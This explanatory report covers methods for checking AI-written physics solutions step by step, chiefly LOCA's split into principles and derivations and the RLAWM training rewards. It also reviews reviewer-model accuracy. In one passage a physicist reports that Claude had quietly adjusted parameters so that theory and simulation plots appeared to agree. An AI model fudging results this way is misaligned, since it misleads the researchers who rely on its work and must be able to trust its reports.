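# Splitting AI physics solutions into principles and derivations so that each step can be checked

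## Why a fluent physics solution is hard to check

Large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write a full solution to a physics problem in minutes. The solution can read smoothly and still rest on a law that does not apply or an equation that does not follow, and ordinary prose makes such mistakes hard to see. One family of methods tries to expose them by rewriting the solution as a series of small steps. Each step states the law, mathematical identity or given condition it rests on and then applies it, and a language model reviews the steps in order. The most developed of these methods is LOCA (Logical Chain Augmentation), which physicists at Peking University introduced in 2025.

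The strongest models now make few mistakes on problems with a definite answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and computing tools, got 49 of the final answers right. The better of the two models with downloadable weights got 27. The graders at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, then found that the errors were in the experts' own solutions.

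So a checking method has less to correct than it had in 2025, but checking is no easier. A physicist who expects one bad solution in fifty still has to read all fifty with the same care. Chandra and colleagues graded only the final answers, so the score doesn't show how many of the 49 arguments were sound.

### Judging the answer and judging the steps

A language model working on a hard problem writes out intermediate reasoning, called its chain of thought, before or along with its answer. Developers want this text mainly because it improves the answers, but *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is also useful because another model can read it. That second model, the reviewer, receives the problem, the solution and an instruction to look for errors. It can spot a false equation without establishing whether the chain of thought reflects how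 the first model really reached its answer.

Answer-level judgement checks only the final result. *PhysElite* (2026), a collection of olympiad-level problems, is a typical case. Three language models receive a reference solution and the response under test, and decide whether the response's final answer is correct. Step-level judgement checks the working line by line, testing whether each claim is true and follows from what came before.

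Checking only the final answer is easy, but it goes wrong more often than one might expect. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Yale physicists Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined six widely used collections of physics problems to find out why strong models scored badly on them. Of the 308 errors they traced to a source, 194 came from a faulty question or reference solution, 95 from the grading, and 19 from the model. In one case, a grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had √6P/18, which is equal to it.

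Comparing a solution's final answer with an answer key does not check the argument. Yeadon and colleagues had three leading models write numbered solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Of the 237 solutions, 130 reached the right answer with no false step, 83 ended in a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer but contained a false step. Most of those false steps were harmless because they were in an abandoned approach or a side remark, or did not change the result. In two solutions, however, the argument for the answer failed. One of these was for a question that asked, among other things, whether a certain resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute to the bridge. The model argued that the *amplitude* decreases and answered "down". The frequency does go down, but because the mute adds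 mass, so the answer was right by luck. Two cases in 237 is not many, but checking against a key would have missed both, along with the false steps in the other 22 solutions.

Yeadon and colleagues had eight models of very different strength review physics solutions. They scored the models on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of flawed solutions a model flags and the share of solutions without flaws it passes, so guessing scores 0.5. When they were not given the correct answer, the models averaged 0.637, and the best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reached 0.844. On average, the models identified the exact step where a flawed solution first went wrong only 26% of the time.

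When the reviewers were given the correct answer, the average rose to 0.796, but they caught many more errors only in solutions whose final answer was wrong. They showed no sign of improvement on the 24 solutions that had a right answer but a false step. For the solutions with wrong answers, the researchers then told seven of the reviewers that each wrong answer was the certified correct one. The share of these solutions that the reviewers flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the honest key. Fable 5 flagged 19% of them, down from 83% with no key. A reviewer with an answer key therefore largely judges the reasoning by whether the final answer matches the key.

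People also find it hard to judge individual steps. In a pilot for the same study, six annotators marked 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% of the time on whether the solution contained an error. They agreed 43% of the time on which step contained the first error, and only 64% of the time when a difference of one step was allowed.

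### The choice that no compiler tests

Programmers can avoid some of this difficulty by running the code to see whether it works. Mathematicians increasingly can too, using software that checks a proof line by line. Physicists can use both methods, but before calculating anything, the solver has to decide which laws hold in the situation and what is safe to neglect, and neither method checks that decision.

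In one question that Ansari and colleagues examined, a projectile explodes in flight and the solver has to work out something about where the fragments land. Physics students learn that the fragments' centre of mass continues along the original path, but this holds only until the first fragment hits the ground and the ground pushes on it. Because the fragments can land at different times, their landing points may not describe the system at any single instant. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol nevertheless applied a centre-of-mass argument to the landing points in all four of its attempts. The theorem is true and the algebra can be correct, but the answer still needs an assumption that the problem does not state. Chandra and colleagues found a similar error in two of their weaker models, which took formulas for a five-dimensional spacetime from a published paper and used them unchanged in a four-dimensional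 problem.

Running code does not reliably catch this kind of mistake. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks, cautions that in theoretical physics, a program that runs and numbers that agree do not show that an analytical argument is valid. The Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz describes an example in *Vibe physics*. He supervised Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Anthropic has since superseded, through a calculation about the debris from colliding electrons and positrons. Within days they had a 20-page draft with equations, references and plots in which theory and simulation agreed. When Schwartz read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match.

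A later draft had a worse error. Claude had taken the central formula, from which everything else in the paper followed, from a different physical system without modifying it. The formula looked natural enough that Schwartz missed the error at first. Confirming that it was the problem took hours, although Claude could then fix it after a short prompt saying what was wrong. Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check Claude's detailed calculations and took agreement among the three as a good sign, but in a few places all three had missed the same terms.

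A formal proof is a stricter check than a numerical test, but it also can't establish that the physics is right. A theorem prover is a program that checks whether a proof establishes a conclusion from stated definitions and assumptions. Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026) stress in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* that scientists must still judge whether the formal statement expresses the intended physics and whether the assumptions suit the system being studied. In a small example written in Lean, a widely used theorem prover, they define a particle by its mass and velocity, require the mass to be positive, set the kinetic energy equal to ½mv², and prove that this energy is never negative. Lean accepts the proof. It would also accept the proof if the particle were meant to be an electron moving at nine-tenths of the speed of light, for which ½mv² gives less than a third of the true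 kinetic energy. The word "nonrelativistic" appears in the example only in a comment, which Lean does not check.

Much of physics has no proof to formalise. Douglas (2026), in *Axioms for physical reasoning*, observes that most results in theoretical physics rest on arguments that physicists trust because they are coherent, agree with other ways of calculating the same quantity and fit experiment. Software can catch a wrong line of algebra, but Douglas thinks the characteristic error in AI-written derivations is an invented assumption or an unphysical premise presented as if it had been derived. This is one physicist's judgement rather than a count of errors, and the Yale audit supports it in part. Misapplied results were among the recurring failures there, but so were answers to a slightly different question from the one asked, and conclusions that held for only some of the cases the question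 allowed.

### Leaps and unnamed laws

The weak point in a physics solution is often a premise, and ordinary solutions present their premises badly. *Mastering Olympiad-Level Physics with Artificial Intelligence* (Jian, Li and colleagues, 2026), one of the LOCA papers, describes two faults in the drafts that models produce. In a talk on the work, Li (2026) added that humans and AI systems both leave out what seems obvious to them.

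One fault is to pack several inferences into a single step. Suppose a block slides from rest down a frictionless ramp of height h and sticks to an identical block at the bottom. A solution might read, "By conservation of energy and momentum, the pair moves off at √(gh/2)." This is correct and names the laws it uses, but it contains two inferences. Conservation of energy gives the first block's speed at the bottom, √(2gh). Conservation of momentum then halves that speed, because the moving mass has doubled. A solver who wrongly applied conservation of energy to the collision as well, where some of the energy turns into heat, would get √(gh) instead. If that solution were also written in one line, the reader would see a different expression under the root but not where the error occurred. Jian and colleagues want each step to be atomic, meaning that it makes one inference and leaves out no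 intermediate ones.

The other fault is to use a law without naming it. Suppose a solution says, "The helium in the insulated container doubles its volume, so its absolute temperature falls to 63% of the starting value." This single inference relies on a rule for gases that expand slowly while pushing against something, such as a piston, and the figure is right for helium under those conditions. If somebody instead opens a valve and lets the gas rush into an empty chamber, the container is still insulated and the volume still doubles, but the temperature hardly changes. A solution that wrongly applied the rule there would contain the same arithmetic. Because the sentence never states the rule, the reader can't check whether it applies to the problem.

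Neither fault makes a solution wrong. Textbooks are full of both, and experts fill the gaps without noticing, so they may credit the writer with correct reasoning that they supplied themselves. Schwartz arrived at a similar remedy without LOCA. Claude's standing instructions for the project forbade using phrases such as "this becomes" to skip steps, and required it either to show the calculation or to admit that it did not know. Still, stating a premise does not test it. A solver can name the centre-of-mass theorem in full and still misapply it, and the error is then caught only if the reviewer notices it.

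### One name, two methods

LOCA addresses both faults by rewriting the draft solution. A language model fills in the missing steps and splits each step into a principle and a derivation, a reviewer looks for errors, and the process repeats. The Peking University physicists have used this idea for two different purposes, under names that are easy to confuse.

The first paper, from October 2025, called the method LOCA and used it to clean collections of science questions and answers. Developers train and test models on such collections, but many of the answers are wrong. The method is used to determine whether to accept an existing answer of unknown quality.

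In November 2025, *LOCA-R* (Jian, Li and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to solving problems. The R stands for reasoning. The adapted method starts from a model's own draft and tries to turn it into a correct solution. On the theory exam of that year's Chinese Physics Olympiad, it scored well above the best human competitor. Li's slides from January 2026 still use "LOCA-R" for the olympiad results and "LOCA" as the heading for both papers. The February 2026 revision of the olympiad paper has a new title and drops the R, so "LOCA" there means something different from "LOCA" in the October paper. From here on, this report calls the October 2025 method "the cleaning version" and the method of the November 2025 paper and its revision "the olympiad version".

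The developers hope this structure will make answers more accurate, make errors easier to find, and help train models and teach people. Each benefit needs its own evidence. Exam scores are evidence of accuracy, but a method that drafts, reviews and redrafts uses far more computation than a single attempt, and the extra computation might explain a gain by itself. The structure could help a reviewer or a physicist find errors without raising scores. In training and teaching, the model or person learning from a solution may not yet have enough physics knowledge to detect a wrong step.

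## Rewriting a solution as principles and derivations

Both versions of LOCA depend on rewriting the draft solution, a step called augmentation. *LOCA* (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the cleaning version, sets out this step in a compact notation.

### From steps to pairs

The draft is a series of steps, (s₁, …, sₙ). Each step starts from a context, which is everything the solver may rely on at that point, and adds to it. The context initially contains only the problem statement, and after the last step it also contains the answer.

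Chain completion fills in the results that the draft skipped, such as the first block's speed in the one-line ramp solution. The model replaces each non-atomic step with two or more smaller ones, so the draft's n steps become m steps, where m is at least n.

Structured decomposition then splits each of the smaller steps into a principle, Pⱼ, which justifies the step, and a derivation, Dⱼ, which carries it out. This turns the draft into a series of pairs, (P₁, D₁), …, (Pₘ, Dₘ). Fang and colleagues' examples of principles include physical laws (Newton's second law), mathematical identities (L'Hôpital's rule, a theorem about limits) and conditions given by the problem (geometric constraints).

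After each step the context grows:

Cⱼ = Cⱼ₋₁ ∪ Pⱼ ∪ Dⱼ

The symbol ∪ means that the new context contains everything in the old one, plus the principle and derivation just added, so a later step can use any earlier result without proving it again. Because nothing is ever removed, "The ball is in free fall" stays in the context even after the ball hits the floor and the statement stops being true. The solution therefore has to say for which part of the motion the statement holds.

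Fang and colleagues took the idea from formal proof systems, where every inference applies a stated rule to stated premises. The resemblance is loose, because a theorem prover accepts only its built-in rules and the axioms it is given, whereas their list of permitted principles ends in an ellipsis and a language model determines what else belongs on it.

### The prompt and its falling apple

One model does all of this in a single pass, using a prompt that Fang and colleagues published. The model receives the problem, the solution and a report of any errors found so far. Its output must start with a section that restates the problem and lists the variables and assumptions, followed by numbered steps and the final answer. The olympiad version has a separate module for that first section.

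Within each step, the model first states what the step takes as given, such as formulas, theorems, geometric relations, approximations and boundary conditions. The prompt requires each of these to be in a box on its own line, in its "most original, general, universal, or standard" form. The model then writes the derivation, numbering the equations so that later steps can refer to them.

The prompt includes a worked example. An apple of mass m falls freely near the ground, and the task is to find its acceleration. The draft has two sentences: the gravity on the apple is mg, and Newton's second law, F = ma, therefore gives a = g. The rewritten solution begins by adding that air resistance is negligible. Its two steps are:

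- **Step 1.** The principle is the formula for gravity near the Earth's surface, F_g = mg. The derivation concludes that the net force on the apple is F_net = F_g = mg, and labels this equation (1).
- **Step 2.** The principle is Newton's second law, F_net = ma. The derivation substitutes equation (1) to get ma = mg, and so a = g.

The draft had treated gravity as the net force without saying so. The rewritten version states this as a separate result, which is the line that would be false for a feather. However, the assumption behind it, that no other force acts, is in the sentence before the box, so somebody who checked only the boxes would find two true formulas and miss the most important premise.

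The prompt also instructs the model not to change the final answer unless the derivation runs into an unavoidable contradiction. This suits the cleaning version, which judges existing answers, but it also encourages the model to look for an argument that reaches the draft's answer, even if that answer is wrong.

### A block on a rough incline

The apple solution was correct to begin with, so it doesn't show what happens to a mistake. Suppose a 2.0 kg block starts from rest and slides 5.0 m down a rough 30° incline. The coefficient of kinetic friction is 0.20 and g is 9.8 m/s². How fast is the block moving at the bottom?

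A compressed solution might read, "The block drops 2.5 m, so by conservation of energy v = √(2gh) = 7.0 m/s." The arithmetic is right and the sentence names a law, but mechanical energy, the sum of kinetic energy K and potential energy U, is not conserved here because friction turns some of it into heat.

Now suppose that the model has to state the law in its most general form. The change in K + U equals W, the work done by friction and by any other force that the potential energy does not account for. To get from there to 7.0 m/s, the derivation needs the line W = 0. The problem gives a coefficient of friction, so that line is visibly false. A corrected version might look like this:

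| Step | Principle | Derivation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Geometry of the incline: h = L sin θ | h = 5.0 × sin 30° = 2.5 m |
| 2 | Newton's second law, perpendicular to the surface | The block stays on the surface, so the forces in this direction balance: N = mg cos 30° = 17.0 N |
| 3 | Kinetic friction: f = μN, opposing the motion | f = 0.20 × 17.0 = 3.4 N |
| 4 | Work done by a constant force along a straight path | W = −3.4 × 5.0 = −17 J |
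| 5 | Energy balance: the change in K + U equals W | K = mgh + W = 49 − 17 = 32 J |
| 6 | Definition of kinetic energy: K = ½mv² | v = √(2 × 32 / 2.0) = 5.7 m/s |

The format does not guarantee that the mistake will surface like this. A model could write K₁ + U₁ = K₂ + U₂ in the box, a standard form of a well-known law, without ever writing W = 0. The reader would then have to remember that the equation fails when there is friction. The augmentation prompt does not ask for the conditions under which a law holds. Asking for the most general form partly makes up for this, but the words "or standard" allow the model to use a less general one.

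### Wrong law or wrong algebra

Another solution to the same problem might handle friction correctly but lose the factor of ½ in the kinetic energy, giving 4.0 m/s. Someone looking only at final answers would see that 7.0 and 4.0 m/s are both wrong, but not that the solutions need different repairs. The 7.0 m/s solution, which conserved mechanical energy, needs new physics (steps 2 to 4 of the table), while the 4.0 m/s solution needs one corrected line.

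For this reason, LOCA gives the principles and the derivations to separate reviewers, and Fang and colleagues' instructions show each reviewer a sample error. The example for principles applies the formula N = mg, which is true on level ground, to a block on an incline. The example for derivations cancels the mass incorrectly in an energy equation and gets ½gh instead of 2gh.

Many errors are harder to classify because the same physical mistake can appear in either a principle or a derivation. If the model boxes the conservation of mechanical energy, the false assumption about the block is a wrong principle. If the model boxes the general energy balance and then sets W to zero, the principle is correct and the error is in the derivation.

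Approximations cause the same difficulty. Jian and colleagues describe a step from an olympiad solution about a plasma, a gas of charged particles. The step began with the correct equation of motion for the ions but then dropped their inertia term as negligible, which was wrong at the frequency given in the problem. The prompt for the cleaning version lists approximations among the things to box, but this one came after the equation, as part of the working.

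Sign conventions are another awkward case. In a problem about an asteroid that radiates heat, the olympiad version wrote the resulting force on each unit of surface area as (2J/3c)**n**, where J is the energy radiated per unit area each second, c is the speed of light and **n** is a unit vector perpendicular to the surface. Departing radiation pushes the surface inwards, so the formula is correct only if **n** points into the asteroid, but the previous step had defined **n** as pointing out. One could call this a misstated law or a failure to carry a definition forward. Either way, a reviewer could not have told from the boxed formula alone whether it was correct.

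Most people solving the block problem tilt their axes to lie along the incline. Like any choice of coordinates, this is neither true nor false, but it determines which component of gravity gets the sine and which gets the cosine. Because the prompt counts geometric relations as principles, swapping the sine and cosine could count as a wrong principle, although most physicists would call it a slip.

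The split is more useful for finding errors than for classifying them. An unclear boundary between principles and derivations does little harm if both reviewers check the doubtful line, but it does more if each assumes the other is responsible for it.

### How small is a step?

Fang and colleagues also apply the method to a real draft solution. The task is to find how the current changes over time when a battery is connected to two metal cylinders standing side by side on the boundary between two conducting media. The draft skips steps and uses undefined symbols. The reviewer model reported five errors in it, and one of those reports misstated the correct formula.

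After the rewrite, the reviewer reported one error. The new solution stated the textbook formula for the capacitance of two parallel cylinders in a single medium, then assigned that whole capacitance to each half of the space. This is wrong because, if the two media are identical, the halves add up to twice the textbook value. In the next round the model inserted the missing factor of ½, and a human expert agreed with the result, which differed from the draft's answer.

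The developers chose this case, so it shows what rewriting can do but not how often it succeeds. The rewrite also departs from their formal description, in which smaller steps replace each step of the draft. The draft used Gauss's law, which relates an electric field to the charge producing it. The model replaced that argument with an equivalent circuit, a capacitor and a resistor in parallel, so it partly solved the problem again by a different method. A sound rewrite therefore doesn't show that the draft's reasoning was sound.

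The rewritten steps are also not all atomic. One of them introduces four relations (the voltages around the circuit, the division of the current, and the behaviour of the capacitor and of the resistor) and combines them into a differential equation. Fang and colleagues' notation includes an IsAtomic function that is supposed to determine whether a step needs splitting, but they give no procedure for evaluating it. The augmentation prompt never uses the word "atomic" and explicitly allows several principles in one step, so in effect the splitting depends on the model.

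The definition alone probably can't settle how large a step should be. Going from ma = mg to a = g relies on the unstated fact that m is not zero, but hardly anyone would want a separate step for that. The right size for a step depends on who will check it. Two runs on the same draft may divide it differently, so having more steps does not by itself mean that a solution is more careful.

Checking each step against a fixed list of formulas is a firmer test. *Infinite Problem Generator* (2026), which describes a system for producing physics training data, includes a prompt that tells a model to match every step of a solution to formulas from selected chapters, and to name a missing chapter if a step matches none of them. The test still relies on the model to do the matching. Because one step can match several formulas, it checks whether a step has a recognised basis, but not whether the step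 is small enough.

Other recent formats require less. The prompt in *PhysicsSolutionAgent* (2026) divides each step into a concept, a calculation and an explanation. In its sample solution, the first concept is that the problem involves two-dimensional projectile motion and needs splitting into components. This identifies the topic but gives a reviewer no law to test. *Reason, Reward, Refine* (2026) trains small models on solutions that put a block of principles before the working. In one sample about a gas, the block states the first law of thermodynamics and then applies it to a compression with no heat flow, so the principle already includes part of the derivation.

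### Earlier ways of putting principles first

Before LOCA, *Take a Step Back* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) introduced step-back prompting, which also makes a model state its principles. The first prompt asks only which concepts and principles a question involves. The second gives the model the question and those principles, and tells it to follow them to solve the problem. For example, if a question asks what happens to the pressure of an ideal gas when its temperature doubles and its volume grows eightfold, the model first recalls the ideal gas law and then works out that the pressure falls to a quarter of its original value.

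Listing the relevant principles before solving raised the score of PaLM-2L, a Google model, from 66.4% to 73.2% on 151 high-school physics questions. Telling the same model to think step by step gave 65%. The scores are dated, but the error analysis is still useful. More than 90% of the remaining errors arose after the model had listed its principles, mostly in the reasoning and the mathematics. Finding a relevant law was apparently easier than using it, at least for school questions, which tend to point to one. The analysis had no separate category for applying a true law where it does not hold, so some of the "reasoning" errors may have been of that kind.

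Step-back prompting produces one list of principles before the solution exists. It doesn't link each law to the line that uses it, and the solution can skip laws on the list or use others. LOCA attaches each principle to a step, which gives a reviewer something specific to check.

Pang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Physics Reasoner*, gave the model a list of formulas instead of relying on its memory for the laws. They collected 1,124 formulas from three textbooks and cut them down to 122, removing duplicates, intermediate results and conclusions that held only for a single example. This favors general forms, much as the LOCA prompt does, except that here people did the selecting. Given a problem, the model writes the known quantities as the beginning of a computer program, picks formulas from the list, adds them as comments and completes the program, which is then run to get the answer.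 Checklists prompt the model to look for common mistakes, such as confusing vectors with scalars.

The method raised GPT-4-turbo's average on three sets of college problems to 53.0%, from 47.1% when the model simply wrote programs. That model too is long out of date. A more lasting drawback is the fixed list's limited coverage, since only about half of the thermodynamics problems used any formula from it. A list can also contain errors. The sample entry that Pang and colleagues print for Kepler's third law has the term `4 * pi ** 2 / G * M`. As code, this multiplies by the mass of the central body, but the law divides by it. Since the formulas enter the program only as comments, the model might well correct the error without the list's help as it writes the code.

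Both methods assume that a model does better when it has the right principle to work from. *PhySense* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests something close to that assumption with 380 problems that an expert can solve quickly with a suitable principle. In one, resistors join the points of a five-by-five grid. One corner is at zero volts, the opposite corner is at V, and a third corner is at V/2. Solving for every point involves 22 unknown voltages. But reflecting the grid across the diagonal through the third corner swaps the 0 and the V, so every point on that diagonal must be at V/2.

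The researchers gave the models each problem with and without a hint about the relevant principle. The hints made little difference, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score in thinking mode rose only from 28.4% to 29.5%. The strongest models of 2025 still failed most of the problems. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models could already identify which principles to use and mostly made mistakes in applying them. That fits what Zheng and colleagues found, but the hints were a weak test. One told the model to consider the system's symmetries without saying what they were.

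The problem paired with this hint asked which of several statements about a chain of 100 quantum spins were true. With the hint, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose exactly the right ones, so it would have received full marks if graded against an answer key. But it justified one choice by translational symmetry, the property of looking the same after a shift along the chain, which this system does not have. Xu and colleagues could identify the error because the model had named the symmetry it was using.

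## Fixing the physical setup before the calculation

GPT-4.1's false symmetry was visible in the line that used it. A false premise is harder to spot when it enters before the first step, while the solver is still working out what the problem describes. In the earlier problem of the block on the rough incline, a solver might misread the 5.0 m that the block slides as the height of the incline. The slope would then be 10 m long, friction would remove 34 J of the block's 98 J, and the block would reach the bottom at 8.0 m/s instead of 5.7 m/s. Because the solver used the right laws and did the algebra correctly, a reviewer who checks only whether each step follows from the ones before it would find nothing wrong. The mistake is in the physical setup: the objects, given quantities, assumptions and applicable laws that define the problem.

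### A ball and a vanishing electric field

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning*, call this kind of failure modelling drift. The model departs from the problem's setup and then reasons consistently about a different problem.

In the main example, a spring launches a positively charged ball of mass m along a smooth horizontal surface from A to B. The ball reaches B at speed √(gR) and enters a smooth quarter-circle rail of radius R, which ends at O, R above B and R to its right. From B onwards, an electric field pushes the ball up and to the right at 45° with a force of √2 mg. The task is to find the ball's speed at O.

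The electric force has components mg upwards and mg to the right, so it does 2mgR of work along the arc. Gravity does −mgR of work. The kinetic energy therefore rises by mgR, from ½mgR to 3/2 mgR, and the speed at O is √(3gR).

The drifting model wrote h_B − h_A = R, as if B were higher than A, although AB is horizontal in the problem. It used this in a faulty energy equation and got v_O² = −gR. A squared speed can't be negative, so an earlier step had to be wrong. The model then set the electric field to zero without rechecking the geometry.

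That change doesn't even rescue the calculation. A ball that enters the rail at √(gR) with no field to help it climbs only R/2 before it stops, so it never reaches O. (The paper's introduction has the ball going down the arc, but the coordinates in the worked solution put O above B.)

### LOCA's interpretation module

The olympiad version of LOCA tries to establish the physical setup before the solution begins. A separate module rewrites the problem under five headings: the physical system, the variables and parameters, the initial conditions, the constraints and assumptions, and the goal. For the ball problem, one constraint would be that A and B are at the same height.

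Jian and colleagues give two reasons for the module. The first is that the symbols and conditions in Olympiad problems are scattered through dense text, so anyone checking a solution has to keep looking back at the problem. The second is that if the model misunderstands the problem at the start, the solution may be wrong however good the later reasoning is.

The module prevents this only if it interprets the problem correctly. It is a language model working from the same text, so it could just as easily list h_B − h_A = R among the constraints. LOCA's reviewers assume that everything before the current step is correct, and Jian and colleagues describe no separate review of the restated problem. A reviewer given the original wording might still notice the discrepancy, but its instructions are to focus on the current step.

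The restatement at least puts the model's interpretation of the problem in one place, where a physicist could check it against the original in a minute or two without following the solution. Whether it also makes answers more accurate is unknown. Jian and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time, on three other parts of the method but not on this one. In their conclusion, they credit the module with making solutions more readable.

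### Training a model on the setup

LOCA prompts the model for the setup without training it. Yang and colleagues train the model to get the setup right, with a method called RLAWM (Reinforcement Learning with Axiomatic World Modeling). In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each problem several times (eight in this case), and each attempt receives a score, called a reward. Training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the ones that scored best.

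Each attempt has two parts, a modelling block that describes the setup and a solving block that contains the working. The modelling block has five fields, which for the ball problem might look like this:

| Field | Contents | Ball problem |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things involved, their properties and the forces on them | Charged ball, spring, rail, electric field |
| Constraints | Stated and implied conditions | AB is horizontal; no friction; the field starts at B |
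| Representation | A coordinate system, timeline, interaction graph, state table or none | Timeline: A to B, B to O, after O |
| Mapping | Laws and equations that express the constraints | Work–energy theorem from B to O |
| Plan | One line for each question | Find the speed at O from the work done on the arc |

The modelling reward, R_M, compares this block with a reference block based on the problem and its official solution. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, extracts three kinds of fragment from both blocks:

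- **A quantity, a law and where the law applies**, such as the speed at O, the work–energy theorem and the arc.
- **Two laws that share a quantity.** Energy conservation at the spring gives the speed at B, which the work–energy theorem then uses on the arc.
- **An assumption, the law that needs it and where the law applies**, such as a frictionless rail, the work–energy theorem and the arc.

A program matches fragments that are identical or differ only in form, and GPT-4o mini then looks for pairs that mean the same thing in different words. Each kind of fragment gets an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the attempt's fragments that match the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's fragments that the attempt contains):

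F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference has five fragments of one kind and the attempt has four, three of which match, then precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and F1 is 0.67. Listing every law in mechanics would lower precision, and listing only the most obvious one would lower recall. R_M is the average of the F1 scores for the three kinds of fragment.

The fragments name laws and quantities but leave out the equations, so an attempt that used the wrong height in the work–energy theorem would still yield the fragment "speed at O, work–energy theorem, arc". The reward would penalize the error in the ball example only if GPT-4o mini extracted "AB is horizontal" as an assumption from the reference and did not find it in the attempt. Valid solutions can also lose marks, because a solution that uses Newton's second law will match few fragments of a reference that uses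 energy.

### Running the working as a program

The solving reward, R_S, is based on running the model's working as code. The model writes its solving block in pseudocode, which is looser than a programming language but more regular than prose. A small language model that stays fixed during training translates the pseudocode into Python, and a checker runs a set of tests on the resulting code.

Another language model writes the tests for each problem before training starts. It draws on a library of 147 templates for physical laws, which come from the reference solutions in PhysReason, a collection of exam and competition problems. Preparing the tests for all 1,080 PhysReason training problems cost $5.35. There are three main kinds:

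- **Invariants** are relations that the physics requires. The ball's kinetic energy must rise by mgR between B and O, to within 1%.
- **Consistency tests** compare an attempt's own numbers. The position it reports for the ball after O must follow from the speed and acceleration it reports.
- **Response tests** change an input and run the program again. If R grows by 10% and the speed at B changes to match, the speed at O should grow by about 5%.

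R_S is the share of tests that the attempt passes. Yang and colleagues illustrate why it is needed with a condensed attempt at the ball problem. The attempt lists all the right forces and correctly cancels gravity with the upward part of the electric force, but then treats the ball's speed as constant, which leaves out the work done by the horizontal part. The speed it gives at O, √(gR), agrees with the path calculated afterwards, so the attempt is internally consistent. It still fails the energy test, because the kinetic energy should have risen by mgR.

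The joint reward also includes R_A, the correctness of the final answers:

R = 0.4 R_M + 0.4 R_S + 0.2 R_A

The setup and the working together count four times as much as the answer. Both rewards depend on a reference solution, so this checker cannot assess solutions to new problems, which LOCA is meant to do. The checker is used to train the model, which then solves new problems without it.

### Results and ablations

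Yang and colleagues trained three small open-weight models on PhysReason and PHYSICS, a collection of university-level problems. They trained each model first on worked solutions and then with reinforcement learning. For RLAWM, GPT-4o mini first rewrote the worked solutions into the two blocks.

The researchers compared RLAWM with the untrained models and with four other rewards. One of these depended only on the final answer. In the other three, a language model graded the whole solution, either unaided, given the reference solution, or using a list of criteria for that problem. Of the four, unaided grading gave the best results in every overall comparison. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers across the test problems.

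| Model | Collection | Untrained | Answer-only reward | Unaided judge | RLAWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | PhysReason | 28.6 | 30.4 | 32.6 | 44.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | PhysReason | 30.0 | 32.8 | 37.1 | 47.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | PhysReason | 19.3 | 22.5 | 23.0 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | PHYSICS | 13.1 | 17.7 | 17.9 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | PHYSICS | 18.5 | 19.2 | 23.8 | 29.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | PHYSICS | 13.2 | 14.8 | 16.7 | 18.3 |

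RLAWM's largest lead over the unaided judge was 12.2 percentage points on PhysReason and 5.2 on PHYSICS. The test sets had 120 and 99 problems, so the lead on PHYSICS is about five problems. Three training runs of the 8B model on PhysReason scored between 47.3% and 49.1%, so the lead there is unlikely to come from a lucky run. Some of the improvement carried over to a separate set of olympiad problems, where the 8B model trained on PhysReason scored 15.2%, against 6.2% with the answer-only reward.

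Both new rewards contributed to the gain. On PhysReason, the 8B model scored 44.0% without the solving reward and 45.3% without the modelling reward. Fragment matching mattered less. When GPT-4o mini instead graded the modelling block from 1 to 5, the model scored 47.1%, which differed from the full method's score by no more than the spread between training runs. Fragment matching helped more when a weaker model did the extracting or grading, beating the 1-to-5 grade by up to 2.8 points.

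Teaching the model the two-block format did not help by itself. With the judge that saw the reference solution, the 8B model scored 32.9% after learning from two-block solutions and 33.2% after learning from ordinary ones. Training with RLAWM's rewards but no worked solutions gave 37.3%, about the same as training with worked solutions and the unaided judge. The model reached 47.9% only with both RLAWM's rewards and two-block solutions. Yang and colleagues didn't test two-block solutions with the unaided judge, the strongest baseline, so some of RLAWM's lead over it might come from the format.

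### Where the checker fails

Yang and colleagues also examined how the checker had scored the 8B model's training attempts on PhysReason. It gave 19.4% of them a solving reward of zero, mostly because the program crashed (11.8% of all attempts) or its variable names did not match those the tests required (another 7.0%). Among attempts that ran and had the right answer, 4.9% got no credit for their working and 5.4% got only partial credit. The checker more often made the opposite mistake of passing an attempt with a wrong answer, at a reported rate of 15.8%.

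One correct attempt at a problem about a gas in a three-step cycle lost marks over a sign convention. The tests used the first law of thermodynamics in the form ΔU = Q − W, where W is the work done by the gas. The attempt consistently used ΔU = Q + W, where W is the work done on the gas. Both forms are standard, but the attempt failed four of the nine tests. This lowered its joint reward by 0.18, nearly as much as the 0.20 that the final answers were worth.

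In the opposite case, a program calculated the two frequencies at the edges of a circuit's resonance. The difference between them, the bandwidth, is R/L, where R is the resistance and L the inductance. The program computed it correctly, but the model then wrote R/(2L) as its answer. The tests checked the program's values, not the written formula, so the attempt got full marks for its working. Yang and colleagues kept the final answer in the reward because of mistakes like this.

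### Separating modelling from calculation

*Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method similar to RLAWM but without an executable checker. Before calculating, the models write a modelling trace that covers the system, its constraints, the governing principles and the equations.

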